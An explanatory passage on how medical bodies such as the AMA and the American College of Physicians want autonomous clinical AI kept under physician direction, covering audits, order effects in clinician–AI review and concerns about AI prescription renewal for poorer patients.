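Henry reports in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts* that the AMA resolved in June 2026 to seek laws allowing autonomous medical AI to work only at the direction of the treating physician. The AMA also voted to study licensing for such systems. The American College of Physicians holds that AI should have only a supportive role in clinical decisions. The Utah Academy of Family Physicians objected to Doctronic's pilot because, it argued, good care still needs human involvement.

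The strongest support for this position is that physicians and AI tend to fail on different cases. Physicians can also lose their licences and can usually be sued. To deal with changes in software, the AMA wants insurers' AI tools audited at least once a year and again after any material change, which would catch new faults sooner than an annual licence review.

But a physician's involvement does not guarantee useful checking. Amoei and colleagues recommend that clinicians record their own judgement before they see the AI's, because either judgement can influence the other. In a trial they cite, the AI gave every diagnosis on the clinician's list in 48% of sampled cases when it answered second, compared with 3% when it answered first. They also recommend sending disagreements to a second clinician. These steps would make review more effective but take far more of physicians' time than approving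 the AI's answer.

That time matters most where physicians are scarce. Lance Downing, a physician at Stanford, told Managed Healthcare Executive that he welcomed anything that kept people from running out of long-term medicines because they could not get an appointment. He did not think it was especially risky for AI to renew prescriptions. He worried more that AI renewal would become the default for poorer patients while wealthier ones still saw a doctor.
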